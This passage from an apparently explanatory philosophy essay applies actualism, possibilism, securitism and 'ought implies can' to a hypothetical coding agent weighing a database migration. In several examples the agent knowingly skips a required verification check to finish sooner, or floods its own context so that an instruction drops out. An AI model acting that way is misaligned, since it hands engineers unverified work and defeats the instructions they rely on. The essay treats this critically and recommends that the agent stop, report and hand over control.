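Even if an agent's later failings affect what it ought to do, it may be improper for the agent to reason from them. Louise worries that because deliberating is how an agent settles what to do, an agent that asks how likely it is to do the right thing has stopped deliberating and started observing itself. The odds may also be unstable, since the agent's decision could change them.

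Louise's counterexample, which comes from Sartre by way of Richard Moran, is a gambler who resolves to quit but has broken every earlier resolution. He would be foolish to treat this one as certain to hold. Louise concludes that people may take account of predictions about themselves when the evidence is very strong, but only roughly, by marking down an option more when they are more likely to fail at it. Higher stakes make it harder to justify ignoring such evidence. For example, if a disaster charity would stop asking others for money once you pledged your life savings, it would be wrong to pledge when you had extremely good reason to expect that you would back out.

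In *I won't do it! Self-prediction, moral obligation and moral deliberation*, Louise (2009) argues that predictions of our own wrongdoing bear on our objective duties, and that we may use them in deliberation under certain conditions. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) likewise finds that a ban on self-prediction goes too far, because imperfect people are responsible for managing themselves. They may have to manage errors of judgment as well as procrastination and anger.

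Baker thinks the difficulty runs deeper, because common sense commits us to three claims that can't all be true:

1. If a state of mind will lead you to do wrong in some situation, you have decisive moral reason to avoid that situation, provided you sacrifice nothing more important.
2. If you have decisive moral reason to do something, you are justified in doing it.
3. You can't justify a wrong act by pointing out that you would otherwise freely do something worse.

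Bob has decisive reason to walk away from his opponent, so by the second claim he is justified in walking away. But walking away is rude, and by the third claim his violent temper can't justify it. Baker concludes that actualists and possibilists can each show that the other's view has absurd implications, but that neither gains much by doing so. Anyone who wants to settle the dispute has to explain which claim is false and why.

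Baker prefers to treat self-control as an imperfect skill. A darts player who can "sort of" hit the bull's-eye is completely free only to throw, and the throw sometimes succeeds. If Bob's temper works like that, he is free to breathe deeply and try to stay calm, but he isn't strictly free to shake hands peacefully. Walking away is then the sensible response to the risk that he will fail to stay calm. Baker suggests that Bob can shake hands peacefully in a looser sense, because he would have a reasonable chance of success if he tried. Society uses this looser sense when it holds people to account, partly to encourage them to try.

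This picture suits a coding agent better than it suits a professor. A developer who says that an agent "can" run the check usually means that it succeeds in some proportion of attempts. But on Baker's picture, some of the agent's future conduct is also the kind of risk that possibilists who follow Zimmerman already count. If the agent tries to run the check and succeeds only half the time, accepting is worth 5, and possibilists and actualists both conclude that it ought to decline.

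The literature has focused on agents that expect to fail. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, hopes to find out what goes wrong in cases like the professor's by starting from the opposite cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do.

Self-prediction also looks different from outside. Louise notes that a third party can estimate the odds more precisely than the agent can while deliberating, and admits that she is unsure how much trouble this makes for her account. A company with logs of a thousand earlier migrations is such a third party. It can treat the agent's habits purely as data, whatever the agent itself may do. (How well language models predict their own behaviour is an empirical matter.)

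### Failures that are not vices

The excuse objection gets much of its force from the fact that the professor's failing is one of character. Goldman and Krister Bykvist pointed out other causes of failure, such as ignorance and lack of dexterity. They did not apply the point to AI, so what follows is an inference.

Suppose the coding agent would fail to complete the comparison of old and new records. It might skip the check to finish sooner, knowing that it should run it. The instruction might have dropped out of the text it is working from. Or it might start the check and be unable to make sense of the results. Only the first case resembles Gabi's. An agent that declines the task because it would lose track of the instruction isn't profiting from its own selfishness, and neither is a surgeon with a tremor who refers a patient to a colleague. An actualist who says that such an agent ought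 to decline is therefore not excusing it from a duty it was merely unwilling to meet.

Even the agent that knowingly cuts the corner did not choose the training that gave it the habit. It is closer to the version of Timmerman and Swenson's Gabi who had no part in becoming selfish. That makes the actualist verdict easier to accept, though the agent's maker may still be responsible for the habit.

Another of Timmerman and Swenson's cases helps to separate shortcuts taken knowingly from ignorance. John sees a child drowning and is too lazy to attempt a rescue. In one version, if he had started swimming, he would have remembered an appointment and turned back. In the other, hidden sharks would have killed him. He seems blameworthy for the child's death only in the version without sharks. Timmerman and Swenson's explanation is that only in that version was there a series of acts that would have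 saved the child, each of which John would have had a subjective duty to perform when he came to it.

We can use the same test without assuming that software is blameworthy. Suppose the coding agent has no evidence of its bad habits and declines a migration merely to avoid the work. If it would have known to run the check when it reached that step, then it could have produced a good migration through a series of steps that were each its duty at the time. If the instruction would have disappeared by then, and nothing else would have prompted it to compare the records, running the check would not have been its subjective duty. In that case there was no such series, even though the agent was technically capable of running the check.

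Louise tentatively suggests a limit on excuses that does not depend on fault. Perhaps nobody may plan around their own expected failure at something a normal agent would have no trouble doing. She means normal human agents, and it is unclear what would count as normal for language models. If the comparison were with similar systems, a coding agent could cite its tendency to lose instructions as an excuse only while other agents lost them too. Once they stopped, it could no longer use that excuse, even if it had not changed.

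## Middle views based on present control and on fallback duties

Goldman revised her version of actualism within two years, after noticing what it implied about acts a person performs at the same time. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. Changing lanes is illegal there and would disrupt traffic, but she is going to do it anyway. Changing lanes without accelerating would disrupt traffic more than doing both. If she accelerates without changing lanes, she will hit the truck. Since she is going to change lanes, it seems she ought to accelerate.

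Now suppose Jones is not going to accelerate, whether or not she changes lanes. Then it seems she ought to stay in her lane, since she will be going too slowly to change lanes without causing serious disruption. But she is still going to change lanes, so it still seems she ought to accelerate. If she followed both pieces of advice, she would drive into the back of the truck, which is the worst thing she could do.

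Each piece of advice treats one thing that Jones is freely doing as settled in order to assess another. But she controls the steering and the pedal equally, so Goldman concluded that neither should count as fixed. We should compare complete combinations instead, which rank from best to worst as follows:

1. stay in lane and don't accelerate;
2. change lanes and accelerate;
3. change lanes and don't accelerate;
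4. stay in lane and accelerate.

Jones ought to do the first, and her duties about the wheel and the pedal follow from that.

Portmore, in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, gives a medical version. Dr. Singh can inject a patient with drug A using her right hand and drug B using her left. Giving both drugs would cure him, giving only one would kill him, and giving neither would leave him in pain for life. She is his jilted lover and is going to give him only A. An actualist who assesses giving drug A by itself must deny that she ought to do it, because she would not give B with it. According to Portmore, even Jackson no longer accepts this conclusion. By 2014, Jackson thought Dr. Singh ought to give A because doing so is an essential part of the best thing she can do.

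Cohen and Timmerman's (2016) general objection in *Actualism Has Control Issues* is that actualists single out some facts about what an agent would do for different treatment, even when the agent has the same control over the others.

A coding agent often makes several choices at once. For example, a single command might start a data migration and set whether the software compares the old records with the new ones. If the agent is about to send the command with the comparison switched off, it should switch the comparison on rather than send nothing.

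### From the same moment to later ones

Some later acts also depend entirely on what a person decides now. Goldman had earlier held that people can do something later if they could take each step towards it when they reached that step. In 1978 she proposed a stricter test, under which people are able now to do something later only if they would do it if they now wanted to. She thought it pointless to assess people by options that fail this test, because they "could not make practical use of" a duty to take them.

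Her new rule is that an agent ought to carry out the best complete sequence of acts that the agent can, in this stricter sense, carry out. The first step has to specify everything the agent does at that moment, as in the tunnel. The sequence extends as far as the agent's present intentions can determine what the agent does, which may be well short of the end of the agent's life. This was the first version of what philosophers now call securitism.

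Portmore's Professor Malice example shows how Goldman's 1978 rule differs from her 1976 rule. A journal invites Professor Malice to review a book. A fair review from him would be worth 100, and declining would be worth 75, because the next best reviewer would do a good job. But he dislikes the book's author, so if he accepted, he would do so intending to write an unfair review, which would be worth −100. He would write a fair review if he now intended to. The 1976 rule implies that he ought to decline, and the 1978 rule implies that he ought to accept and write a fair review. The later rule seems right here, since the only obstacle to a fair review is the intention he is forming as he reads the invitation.

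Securitists can still allow for failings that present intentions can't prevent. Jackson and Pargetter defended the woman who books a taxi because she is going to drink too much. Portmore agrees with them in cases where she will drink too much whatever she now decides. But if her drinking depends on how she now responds to her reasons, she can't treat it as a fact to plan around.

The same distinction separates two variants of the migration case. In the late-shortcut variant, no plan that the agent makes now would get it to run the check, so securitists conclude that it ought to decline. In the checklist variant, they think it ought to accept and write the checklist. They can require the checklist because the agent can't now ensure that it will run the check without one. Possibilists also think the agent ought to accept, but they can't require the checklist. Securitists therefore get the practical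 advice right without lowering the standard for the finished job.

### Portmore's conditions

Goldman's test has a weakness, which is that people don't directly control what they want. If someone would do a thing only if she had different desires, it is unclear that she is able to do it. In his 2011 book *Commonsense Consequentialism*, Portmore therefore set out more detailed conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in full. In plain words, an agent can secure a course of action now if there is some intention, together with some set of background attitudes such as beliefs and desires, that meets three conditions:

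- Success: if the agent had that intention and those attitudes now, it would carry out the course.
- Capacity: the agent is able to have them now.
- Good reasons: the agent would have them if it knew all the relevant facts and responded to those facts exactly as it should.

The intention need not cover the whole course of action. A new graduate student can't intend to write every part of her dissertation, because some of it will concern ideas she hasn't studied yet. But she may be able to secure a PhD now if a narrower intention, such as to enrol and do the work, would lead to one.

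The last condition excludes courses of action that an agent could secure only by deceiving itself. Suppose Doug would eat a healthy dinner instead of pizza only if he came to believe, irrationally, that his life depended on it. He has no duty to believe this, so as of this afternoon he has no duty to eat the healthy dinner.

Under securitism, we first find the best complete courses of action that the agent can secure. A smaller act is permissible if and only if at least one of those courses includes it. A parent ought to feed her daughter because she ought to feed her properly, even though there are many wrong ways to feed a child. Likewise, it can be true that the agent ought to accept even though there are careless ways to accept.

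Portmore's conditions are fairly easy to apply to a coding agent if we treat the plans and working assumptions it writes down as its intentions and attitudes, though that reading is an inference. For a careful migration to count as something the agent can secure, the checklist has to work, and the agent must be able to write it and keep it in view, which it can't do if the developer has blocked it from saving files. The plan also must not rest on a falsehood. If the agent would run the check only after writing down the false assumption that someone will die otherwise, the migration doesn't count.

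In the later draft, Portmore shifts his focus from intentions to the capacity to respond to reasons. He supposes that children of a certain age always choose one marshmallow now over two in fifteen minutes. They would wait if they intended to, but they can't grasp and act on the reason for waiting. He thinks we wouldn't say they are obliged to wait. He calls this view "rationalist possibilism" because it also assesses complete courses of action first. It still belongs with securitism here, because it excludes any course of action that the agent won't follow no matter how it responds now.

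"Ensure" is a strong word for software that behaves partly at random. Portmore compares prospects, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, because there may be no fact about how a pair of dice would have landed if someone had thrown them. If we apply this to the migration, the agent should accept only if its best available plan gives a chance of success above 0.6. A checklist that raised its chance to 95% would be good enough, and one that raised it to only 50% would not. An engineer who wants to know whether the agent ought to accept should therefore measure how often it succeeds under the best plan it could adopt, which may be far more often than it succeeds by default. (*Probabilism* develops a separate view for agents whose future free choices are still open.)

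### Sally and the kidnappers

Jacob Ross agrees with Portmore that an agent should hold fixed only what is not up to it, but disagrees about the time at which something must be up to the agent. In a case based on his, Sally has an impeccable character, but Satanists will kidnap her and corrupt it through no fault of hers. Five years from now, she will still be able to avoid killing anyone. But nothing she resolves today would lead her to do so, and the most she can secure today is that she will kill one person instead of two.

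Portmore's 2011 view implies that, as of today, Sally ought to kill exactly one person in five years' time, but that when the day comes she ought to kill nobody. Cohen and Timmerman criticise possibilism's rivals for this kind of reversal, which can happen here without Sally doing anything wrong.

Ross's rule avoids this problem by covering every moment from now on. If, at any such moment, all the best courses the agent can then secure include a certain act, and whether the agent does that act won't depend on its later intentions, then the agent ought to do it. Whether Sally kills anyone will depend on her intentions in five years, so the options she has today create no duty to kill. In five years she will be able to secure a course in which she kills nobody, and no later intention will make a difference. So she already ought, today, to kill nobody.

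Securitists who side with Portmore can reply that this concedes too much to possibilists, since nothing Sally does today will stop her from killing. But Ross's version is probably better for writing down a standard in advance. Suppose the most a coding agent can secure at the start of a job is that it will skip one later check instead of two, although it could run each check when it gets there. Under Portmore's version, the agent's duties at the start would include skipping one check, which would be a bad thing to write into a specification.

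In the late-shortcut variant, both versions imply that the agent ought to decline the job. Ross can add that if it accepts anyway, it ought to run the check when the time comes.

### Does securitism still let people off?

Travis Timmerman and Jean-Paul Vessel object that securitism has much the same faults as actualism. It still lets people escape duties by having bad dispositions, and it sometimes requires them to do terrible things.

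Timmerman and Cohen show this in *Moral Obligations* with a crueller version of the case of Gabi, who will spend her $500 on herself instead of saving three lives, whatever she now intends. In this version, the three people will die painlessly if she spends the money on herself today and in great pain if she does so tomorrow. The best outcome she can now ensure is their painless death, so securitists have to say that she ought to spend the money on herself today. Yet she could save all three by keeping the money today and deciding tomorrow to use it for them.

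In Timmerman and Cohen's other example, which has a worse result, a professor named Smith could help a student with a paper. If she agreed, she would plagiarise the paper and murder the student to hide it. If she declined, she would plagiarise it and talk the student into giving up philosophy. Nothing she now intends would lead to her helping the student, so the best she can secure is the outcome in which she declines. By the conjunction principle, Smith therefore ought to plagiarise the paper. Timmerman and Cohen argue that no view with a single "ought" can avoid such results by limiting that "ought" to what the agent can control at present.

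Securitists reply that the alternative gives people duties they can't use. Portmore imagines Safar, who will save a thousand lives, including his own, if he enters the right seven-digit combination into a safe on his first attempt. He would enter each digit if he intended to at the right moment, so the traditional possibilist account counts opening the safe as one of his options. But he can hold only one digit in mind at a time, and nobody will prompt him. Even if someone told him the combination now, he couldn't use it. Portmore finds it absurd to say he is obliged to open the safe.

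His second case concerns a person who goes through something like teletransportation, which may or may not preserve identity. Before the process, "Pre" has to answer an invitation to write a review. Afterwards, "Post" would have to write it, but would put it off week after week whatever Pre did. On the traditional possibilist account, Pre ought to accept if Pre and Post are the same person and ought to decline if they are not. Portmore thinks the answer should depend on whether Pre can get Post to write the review, not on whether they are the same person.

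Securitism helps when one copy of a model accepts the migration and a second copy is supposed to run the check. Unlike possibilists, securitists don't need to settle whether the copies are one agent. They only have to ask whether the first copy can do something now, such as leave a clear instruction, that would get the second copy to run the check.

The reply is less convincing about Gabi, whose problem is selfishness rather than a poor memory like Safar's. Securitists have to treat the two alike because both lack present control. Someone who thinks selfishness is never an excuse will find the case of the safe irrelevant. But a coding agent that skips its check because it loses track of the instruction is much more like Safar than Gabi, and securitism gives a sensible answer in that case.

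### First duties and second-best duties

Another response to these cases is to rank an agent's duties instead of giving a single verdict, since some wrong choices are better than others.

Michael McKinsey (1979) proposed a ranking of duties with as many levels as the agent has better options. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, Ben can press one of three buttons or none. The first button kills one person, the second kills two, and the third kills three. If he presses none, nobody dies. Ben presses the third button. On McKinsey's view he breaks three duties: a primary duty to press nothing, a secondary duty to press the first button, and a tertiary duty to press the second. If he had pressed the second button, he would have broken only two.

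Formally, we rank all the complete courses open to the agent. The agent has a duty of level *n* to do an act if every course of rank *n* includes the act and the agent will leave out some part of every higher-ranked course. Because of the second condition, the lower duties exist only if the agent is not going to do better. If Ben had pressed nothing, he would have had no secondary duty to press the first button, and so could not have broken one.

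In McKinsey's view, an agent's primary duty is the same as in possibilism. Goldman also recognised secondary duties, but only one level of them. In her view, the primary duty is the securitist one from 1978, and the secondary duty follows her 1976 rule, which takes the agent's actual character as given. Suppose a professor would accept a review only in order to harm the student, but could decide now to write it properly. The professor has a primary duty to accept the review and write it properly, and a secondary duty to decline. Goldman thought it better to meet the secondary duty than to break both.

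The difference matters in the late-shortcut variant. On McKinsey's view, the coding agent has a primary duty to accept and run the check, and a secondary duty to decline. On Goldman's view, it has no duty to accept at either level, because it can't now ensure that it will run the check. If the agent declined, an evaluator using McKinsey's scheme would record a shortfall, but one using Goldman's would not.

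Timmerman and Cohen combine these ideas by separating two kinds of "ought". The moral "ought" is possibilist, so Smith morally ought to help the student. The practical "ought" covers only what the agent can now ensure and is supposed to minimise wrongdoing in the circumstances, so she practically ought to decline. Only the practical "ought" is meant to guide her choice. Timmerman and Cohen say in their discussion of the friend's gig that someone sometimes practically ought to act wrongly now to prevent herself from doing something worse later.

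Timmerman (2019), in *Effective altruism's underspecification problem*, describes the hybrid view he prefers as possibilist about what makes an act right and actualist about how to decide what to do. This resembles the distinction between a standard and a target, although he is writing about people, not software.

Timmerman and Cohen also offer a hybrid with two moral obligations. One depends on what the agent can ensure with its actual character. The other depends on the character it would have had, with the same skills and capacities, if it had always met obligations of the first kind. To show how their two hybrids differ, they imagine an "instant agent", a version of Smith who has just come into existence with a fully formed mind and a rotten character. She has no past wrongs to correct, so she has no duty to help the student on the two-obligation hybrid, though she does on the hybrid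 with one obligation and a practical "ought".

A newly trained model is arguably the closest real example of an instant agent. If so, the two-obligation hybrid would excuse all of its first failures, but would excuse later ones only to the extent that behaving better earlier would not have changed the model. The other hybrid seems more useful for assessment, because it applies the same standard whatever the system's history. Its drawback is that it implies a system can fall short of a moral duty because of a disposition it did nothing to acquire. This is easier to accept if falling short does not imply blame.

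### Chisholm's puzzle

A duty to decline work because one won't do it properly is a "contrary-to-duty" obligation, meaning one that takes effect when the agent breaks another duty. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that such duties are hard to express in formal logic. In his example, a man ought to go to help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. These four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others.

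The migration has the same structure. Let c mean that the agent runs the check, and s mean that it switches customers over to the new database. O means "it ought to be that", and ¬ means "not":

1. O(c)
2. O(c → s)
3. ¬c → O(¬s)
4. ¬c

In standard deontic logic, O(c) means that the agent runs the check in every ideal world. Statements 1 and 2 imply that the agent also switches the customers over in every ideal world, which is O(s). Statements 3 and 4 imply O(¬s). The agent therefore ought to switch the customers over and ought not to, which standard deontic logic does not allow.

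Rewriting statement 3 as O(¬c → ¬s), so that it matches statement 2, removes the contradiction but makes the statement trivially true. The agent runs the check in every ideal world, so any claim about what it does in an ideal world without the check is true by default. O(¬c → s) would be just as true, even though it has the agent switching customers over to unchecked records.

This logic only divides worlds into ideal ones and the rest, so it cannot express "do X; if you will not, do Y". That requires a ranking of the worlds that are not ideal and a notation for the conditional duties that Greenspan and Zimmerman appeal to. O(Y | ¬X) holds if the agent does Y in the best of the worlds where it doesn't do X. For the migration, O(¬s | ¬c) is true because leaving the customers on the old database is better than moving them to unchecked records. This is compatible with O(c) and with O(s).

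The rules must also specify when a conditional duty becomes an actual one, because it can't be enough that the condition is true. Portmore gives the example of Katia, a criminal who is going to kill a police officer named Lazar for his gun. Lazar's brother Leo will then come after her, and she will need a gun to defend herself. She can't argue that since Leo is going to come after her, she ought to kill Lazar and take his gun. Leo will come only because she is going to kill Lazar, and she can still choose not to.

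Portmore therefore allows the inference only when nothing the agent now does, thinks, feels or intends can alter the condition. In the late-shortcut variant, the coding agent may infer that it ought to decline because it is going to skip the check. In the checklist variant, it is not entitled to that inference, because it can still write the checklist.

Finally, the rules need to be tied to times, because the second-best choice changes as the job goes on. Before the agent accepts the job, the fallback is to decline. Once it has accepted and copied the records, it can no longer decline and needs a different fallback.

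### A fallback for the coding agent

For the migration, the duties might read as follows. Accept the job, run the check and then switch the customers over. If you can't ensure that you will run the check, decline. If you have started and have not run the check, then:

1. Stop. Leave the customers on the old database and write nothing more to the new one.
2. Report. State which records you have copied, that you have not compared them, and why you stopped.
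3. Hand over. Give the human engineer the logs and control of the job.

If an agent stops without reporting, the engineer may think that the copied records are complete. An agent that reports but doesn't hand over the job may leave nobody in charge of finishing it.

Suppose a handover partway through is worth 5, slightly less than declining at the start, because the engineer has to work out what the agent did. An agent that switches customers over to unchecked records and ruins them breaks three of McKinsey's duties: to do the job properly, to decline it, and to hand it over. An agent that stops and hands over breaks only the first two. The second agent has done better, but a fair assessment would still show that it fell short, because otherwise developers might train agents to start jobs and abandon them.

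The condition for stopping should be something the company can observe, such as a missing comparison log, so that the fallback does not depend on the agent admitting a fault. The same three steps apply if the agent discovers only after starting that it lacks a permission. Whether models actually stop and report is an empirical question.

At the moment of the offer, the views give these verdicts:

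| View | Missing access | Late shortcut | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | Decline | Accept and run the check | Accept and run the check |
| Simple actualism | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Securitism | Decline | Decline | Accept, using the checklist |
| McKinsey's ranked duties | Decline | Accept and run the check; failing that, decline | Accept and run the check; failing that, decline |
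| Goldman's two levels | Decline | Decline | Accept, using the checklist; failing that, decline |
| Timmerman and Cohen's moral and practical "oughts" | Decline | Morally, accept and run the check; practically, decline | Accept on both counts, using the checklist |

The verdict for simple actualism in the last column assumes that the agent compares only "accept" with "decline". If it accepted, it would work without a checklist and do the job badly. If "write the checklist first" is also an option, actualists favour that instead, and their practical advice is the same as the securitists'. The choices of an agent that follows actualism therefore depend heavily on who draws up its list of options.

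## What an AI system can do, and whether ought implies can

On every view in the table above, the coding agent should decline the migration when it lacks write access to the new database. The views agree because they all include the principle that ought implies can. Some philosophers reject this principle, and those who accept it disagree about what "can" means. The meaning of "can" is especially problematic for software, because a model that fails a task may succeed on the next try, with a clearer prompt, or after a week of further training.

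### Blame, directions and broken promises

Kant, Sidgwick, G. E. Moore and Derek Parfit accepted the principle that "ought" implies "can", according to *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016). Most of the principle's defenders think it is true because of what the words mean, much as "every bachelor is male" is.

One argument for it appeals to the fairness of blame. Henne and colleagues reconstruct it from two premises:

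1. Nobody is to blame for failing to do something they could not do.
2. A person ought to do something only if they would be to blame for not doing it.

It follows that people ought to do only what they can do. But the second premise is doubtful for objective duties. Goldman's doctor, who gives penicillin to a patient with an undetected allergy, does the objectively wrong thing, yet hardly anyone would blame him. The premise also has an implausible consequence for software. If nobody can sensibly blame a coding agent, then the agent has no duties at all, however capable it is.

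Another argument for "ought implies can" is that it is pointless to tell someone to do what they can't. Telling an agent without write access to copy the records, for example, achieves nothing. That is a good reason not to give the instruction, but Feldman's ornery child has already shown that what we should tell someone to do can differ from what they ought to do. Bart Streumer offers other arguments for the principle, which Henne, Semler and colleagues (2019) reject in *Against Some Recent Arguments for 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*.

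*How "ought" exceeds but implies "can"* suggests that each side is right about one use of "ought". People use the word to describe responsibilities, which can exceed what someone is able to do. They also use it to encourage people to act, which isn't worthwhile when the action is impossible. Two behavioural experiments supported this account. The first use corresponds roughly to a standard and the second to a target, though this is an inference. For example, a company could keep "every record arrives intact" as its standard for a system that will never fully meet it, but leave the phrase out of the system's instructions.

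Opponents of the principle that ought implies can point to people who make themselves unable to do their duty. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used a case of this kind in 1984. In a later version, Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. He decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11.45. If inability cancels a duty, Adams has freed himself from his promise by staying at home. A coding agent told to run a check could do something similar by printing thousands of lines of needless output early in the job, so that the instruction drops out of the text it is working from.

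One reply keeps the principle that ought implies can by using Goldman's dated duties, which hold at particular times. At 11.45 it is no longer true that Adams ought to be at the restaurant by noon, but at 11.30 he had a duty to set off, which he broke. An evaluator with complete logs could adopt this version with little loss, since the logs would show when the coding agent flooded its own working text.

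Sinnott-Armstrong holds that "ought" only conversationally implies "can". Someone who says that Adams ought to come usually suggests that he can, but the statement may be true even if he can't. Peter Graham (2011) also rejects the principle, citing cases in which people seem to have duties they cannot meet. Henne and colleagues point out that sceptics often rely on their own reactions to such cases, which other people may not share.

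### Experiments on ordinary judgement

Buckwalter and Turri ran eight experiments with online participants in the United States for *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (2015). In the first, 80 people read that Walter had promised to collect Brown from the airport, but that a serious car accident (or, in another version, clinical depression) left him unable to. They then chose one of four statements, which combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". Most chose "obligated but not able" (80% of those who read about the accident and 88% of those who read about the depression).

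The pattern held across several versions of the story. When a lifeguard could reach only one of two distant swimmers, 93% thought she had a duty to rescue both. When a man with legs paralysed since birth saw a girl drowning, 95% thought he ought to save her. The figure was also 95% when no human could have swum fast enough, which suggests that people will sometimes judge a person by what only a flawless agent could do.

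Participants treated legal obligation differently. When sudden paralysis stopped the man from swimming, 78% thought he still had a moral obligation, but 74% of those asked about the law thought he had no legal one. Participants also blamed people very little for failing to do what they couldn't do. Average blame for Walter after the accident was 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 7. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that ordinary morality rejects "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can".

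Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, asked people whether it was still true at 11.45 that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon, although he could no longer get there in time. When Adams had stayed at home on purpose, 60% agreed. When he had left on time and his car had broken down, 68% disagreed. In a second experiment, judgements about what someone ought to do correlated with judgements of blame and not with judgements of ability. In a third, the same pattern held for moral duties, but not for what someone ought to do to satisfy their own desires.

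The two teams therefore got different results for accidents. Most people said that Walter was obligated after his car crash, but most denied that Adams ought to come after his breakdown. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference, because only Chituc and colleagues asked about a particular moment after the inability began.

In *Does ought imply can?*, Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017) tested the effect of wording. They suspected that people who chose "obligated but not able" were summarising the plot, in which Walter took on an obligation and then became unable to meet it. With the original wording, 88% chose that answer, as before. When the options instead read "obligated, even if not able" and "not obligated, because not able", only 5% chose the first and 88% chose the second. Just putting the inability before the obligation in the original options brought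 the split close to even, at 47.5% to 52.5%.

The new wording isn't neutral either, since "because" offers people a ready-made reason. Kurthy and colleagues anticipated this complaint and ran four more studies with a revised design, in which a large majority gave answers compatible with the principle. But in these stories Walter is unlucky, not at fault. The best experimental evidence against the principle is still the case in which Adams stayed at home. That evidence is mixed, because 60% is a modest majority and people who say that Adams "ought" to come may partly mean that he is at fault.

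Henne and colleagues think these results show that the principle is not true by definition. If it were, competent speakers would reject exceptions to it, just as they would reject the claim that someone is a female bachelor. That seems right, at least for ordinary English. The results don't show that the principle is false, but they do suggest that when a system cannot do something, people will want to know who made it unable before they make a judgement.

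### Six readings of "can"

Even defenders of the principle mean different things by it. Van Berkel and Lyon collect ten readings in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* and state each in STIT ("seeing to it that") logic. Six of them matter for AI systems. In the table, φ stands for "the old and new records get compared", O means "it ought to be the case for the agent that", ◇ means "it can still become true that", and [i] means "the agent sees to it that". The right-hand column applies their definitions to the migration.

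| Ought implies... | Formula | If the agent ought to get the records compared, then... |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | Oφ → ¬O¬φ | it has no duty to leave them uncompared |
| Actual possibility | Oφ → ◇φ | the comparison can still happen, whoever runs it |
| Ability | Oφ → ◇[i]φ | the agent has a choice that guarantees the comparison |
| Ability and opportunity | Oφ → (◇[i]φ ∧ ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ) | it has such a choice, and the comparison might also not happen |
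| Control | Oφ → (◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ) | it can guarantee the comparison and can also guarantee that there is none |
| Ought to be able | Oφ → O◇[i]φ | it ought to have a choice that guarantees the comparison |

Logical possibility rules out only contradictory demands. Actual possibility is also too weak to excuse an agent without access, because the human engineer could still do the job. The ability reading does excuse it. Adding opportunity removes duties to bring about things that are already settled, so if a separate program always compares the records, the agent has no duty to see that they get compared. (In everyday speech, "opportunity" also covers things like permissions. Here they already count under ability, which means what the agent can guarantee at that moment.)

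Van Berkel and Lyon call the control reading perhaps too strong, and the migration shows why. Suppose an engineer might run the comparison whatever the agent does. Then the agent can't guarantee that no comparison is run, so on this reading it has no duty to ensure that one is run.

The word "guarantee" is a problem for systems that behave partly at random. A model that runs its check 99 times in 100 can't guarantee that it will run it, so on a literal version of the ability reading it would have no duty to do so. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas avoided a similar problem by requiring their drone to stay away from the playground only "with high probability". Anyone who applies the principle to language models will have to do the same and decide how high the probability must be.

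### When every step is within reach

Goldman's two accounts of ability over time give different results for the late-shortcut variant. The agent can finish the migration properly in the sense of her 1976 account, because each step will be open to it when it gets there, but not in the sense of her 1978 account, because it would skip the check even if it now wanted to run it. If "ought" implies "can", the agent may therefore have a duty to finish properly when "can" has the 1976 sense, but not when it has the 1978 sense.

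An engineer could test for both. For the first, she would save the job's state just before the check, restart the agent from that point with a clear instruction, and see whether it can run the check. For the second, she would give the agent the best plan she could at the start, then leave it alone.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, makes a related distinction between "natural" and "intrinsic" capability. Natural capability is a model's success rate on a task when it works unaided. Intrinsic capability is its success rate when testers supply correct answers to the earlier tasks that the task depends on. Intrinsic capability resembles Goldman's first sense of ability, although this comparison is the report's own inference and the measure does not involve intentions.

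The two rates can differ greatly. Suppose a migration has ten steps, the agent succeeds at each step 95% of the time when the earlier steps have gone well, and one failure ruins the job. The chance of a good migration is then 0.95¹⁰, or just under 60%. The agent can almost always do each step, yet it ought to decline in the original migration case, where accepting was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 60%.

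### One try, ten tries and a better prompt

The claim that a model "can" do something may mean that it succeeds in a single sampled answer or in the best of many. It may also mean that the model would succeed with a better prompt, with tools such as a calculator or a search engine, or after further training, and these claims need different evidence.

If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. That figure is useful only if someone can recognise the correct answer and the failures are harmless. Picking one of the ten answers at random still gives a 20% chance of being right. An agent working on a test copy of the database can run the migration ten times and keep a run that passes the comparison, so accepting is worth about 8.9, compared with 6 for declining. An agent working on the live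 database may ruin it on the first attempt, so accepting is worth only 2.

The tries may not be independent either. A 20% average over many problems could mean that the model always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest. In that case, ten tries per problem would leave the score at 20%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore sorts tasks by the model's chance of success on each one. The tasks range from those where a correct answer is practically impossible to those the model solves reliably. Repeated sampling helps mainly with the tasks in between, where results are highly variable.

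A single failure is equally weak evidence about what a system can do. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may fail an item because of unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a fault in the program that reads its answer. The paper treats capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar items. An evaluator who saw the coding agent botch one migration would not yet know whether it could have done better.

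### What a model capability is

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw on philosophers' work on human abilities. Roughly, they think a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They count a model as trying to add two numbers if adding them is the best explanation of its output, without assuming that models really try.

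One way to test whether a model can do a task is to vary the question. If a model answers "57" to 23 + 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the symbol. A model told to answer "57" to everything fails the first part of the test. Its original answer is correct only by coincidence, so it is no evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin mention a real case in which BERT, an early language model, scored well on a test of logical inference largely by using crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples on which those rules gave wrong answers.

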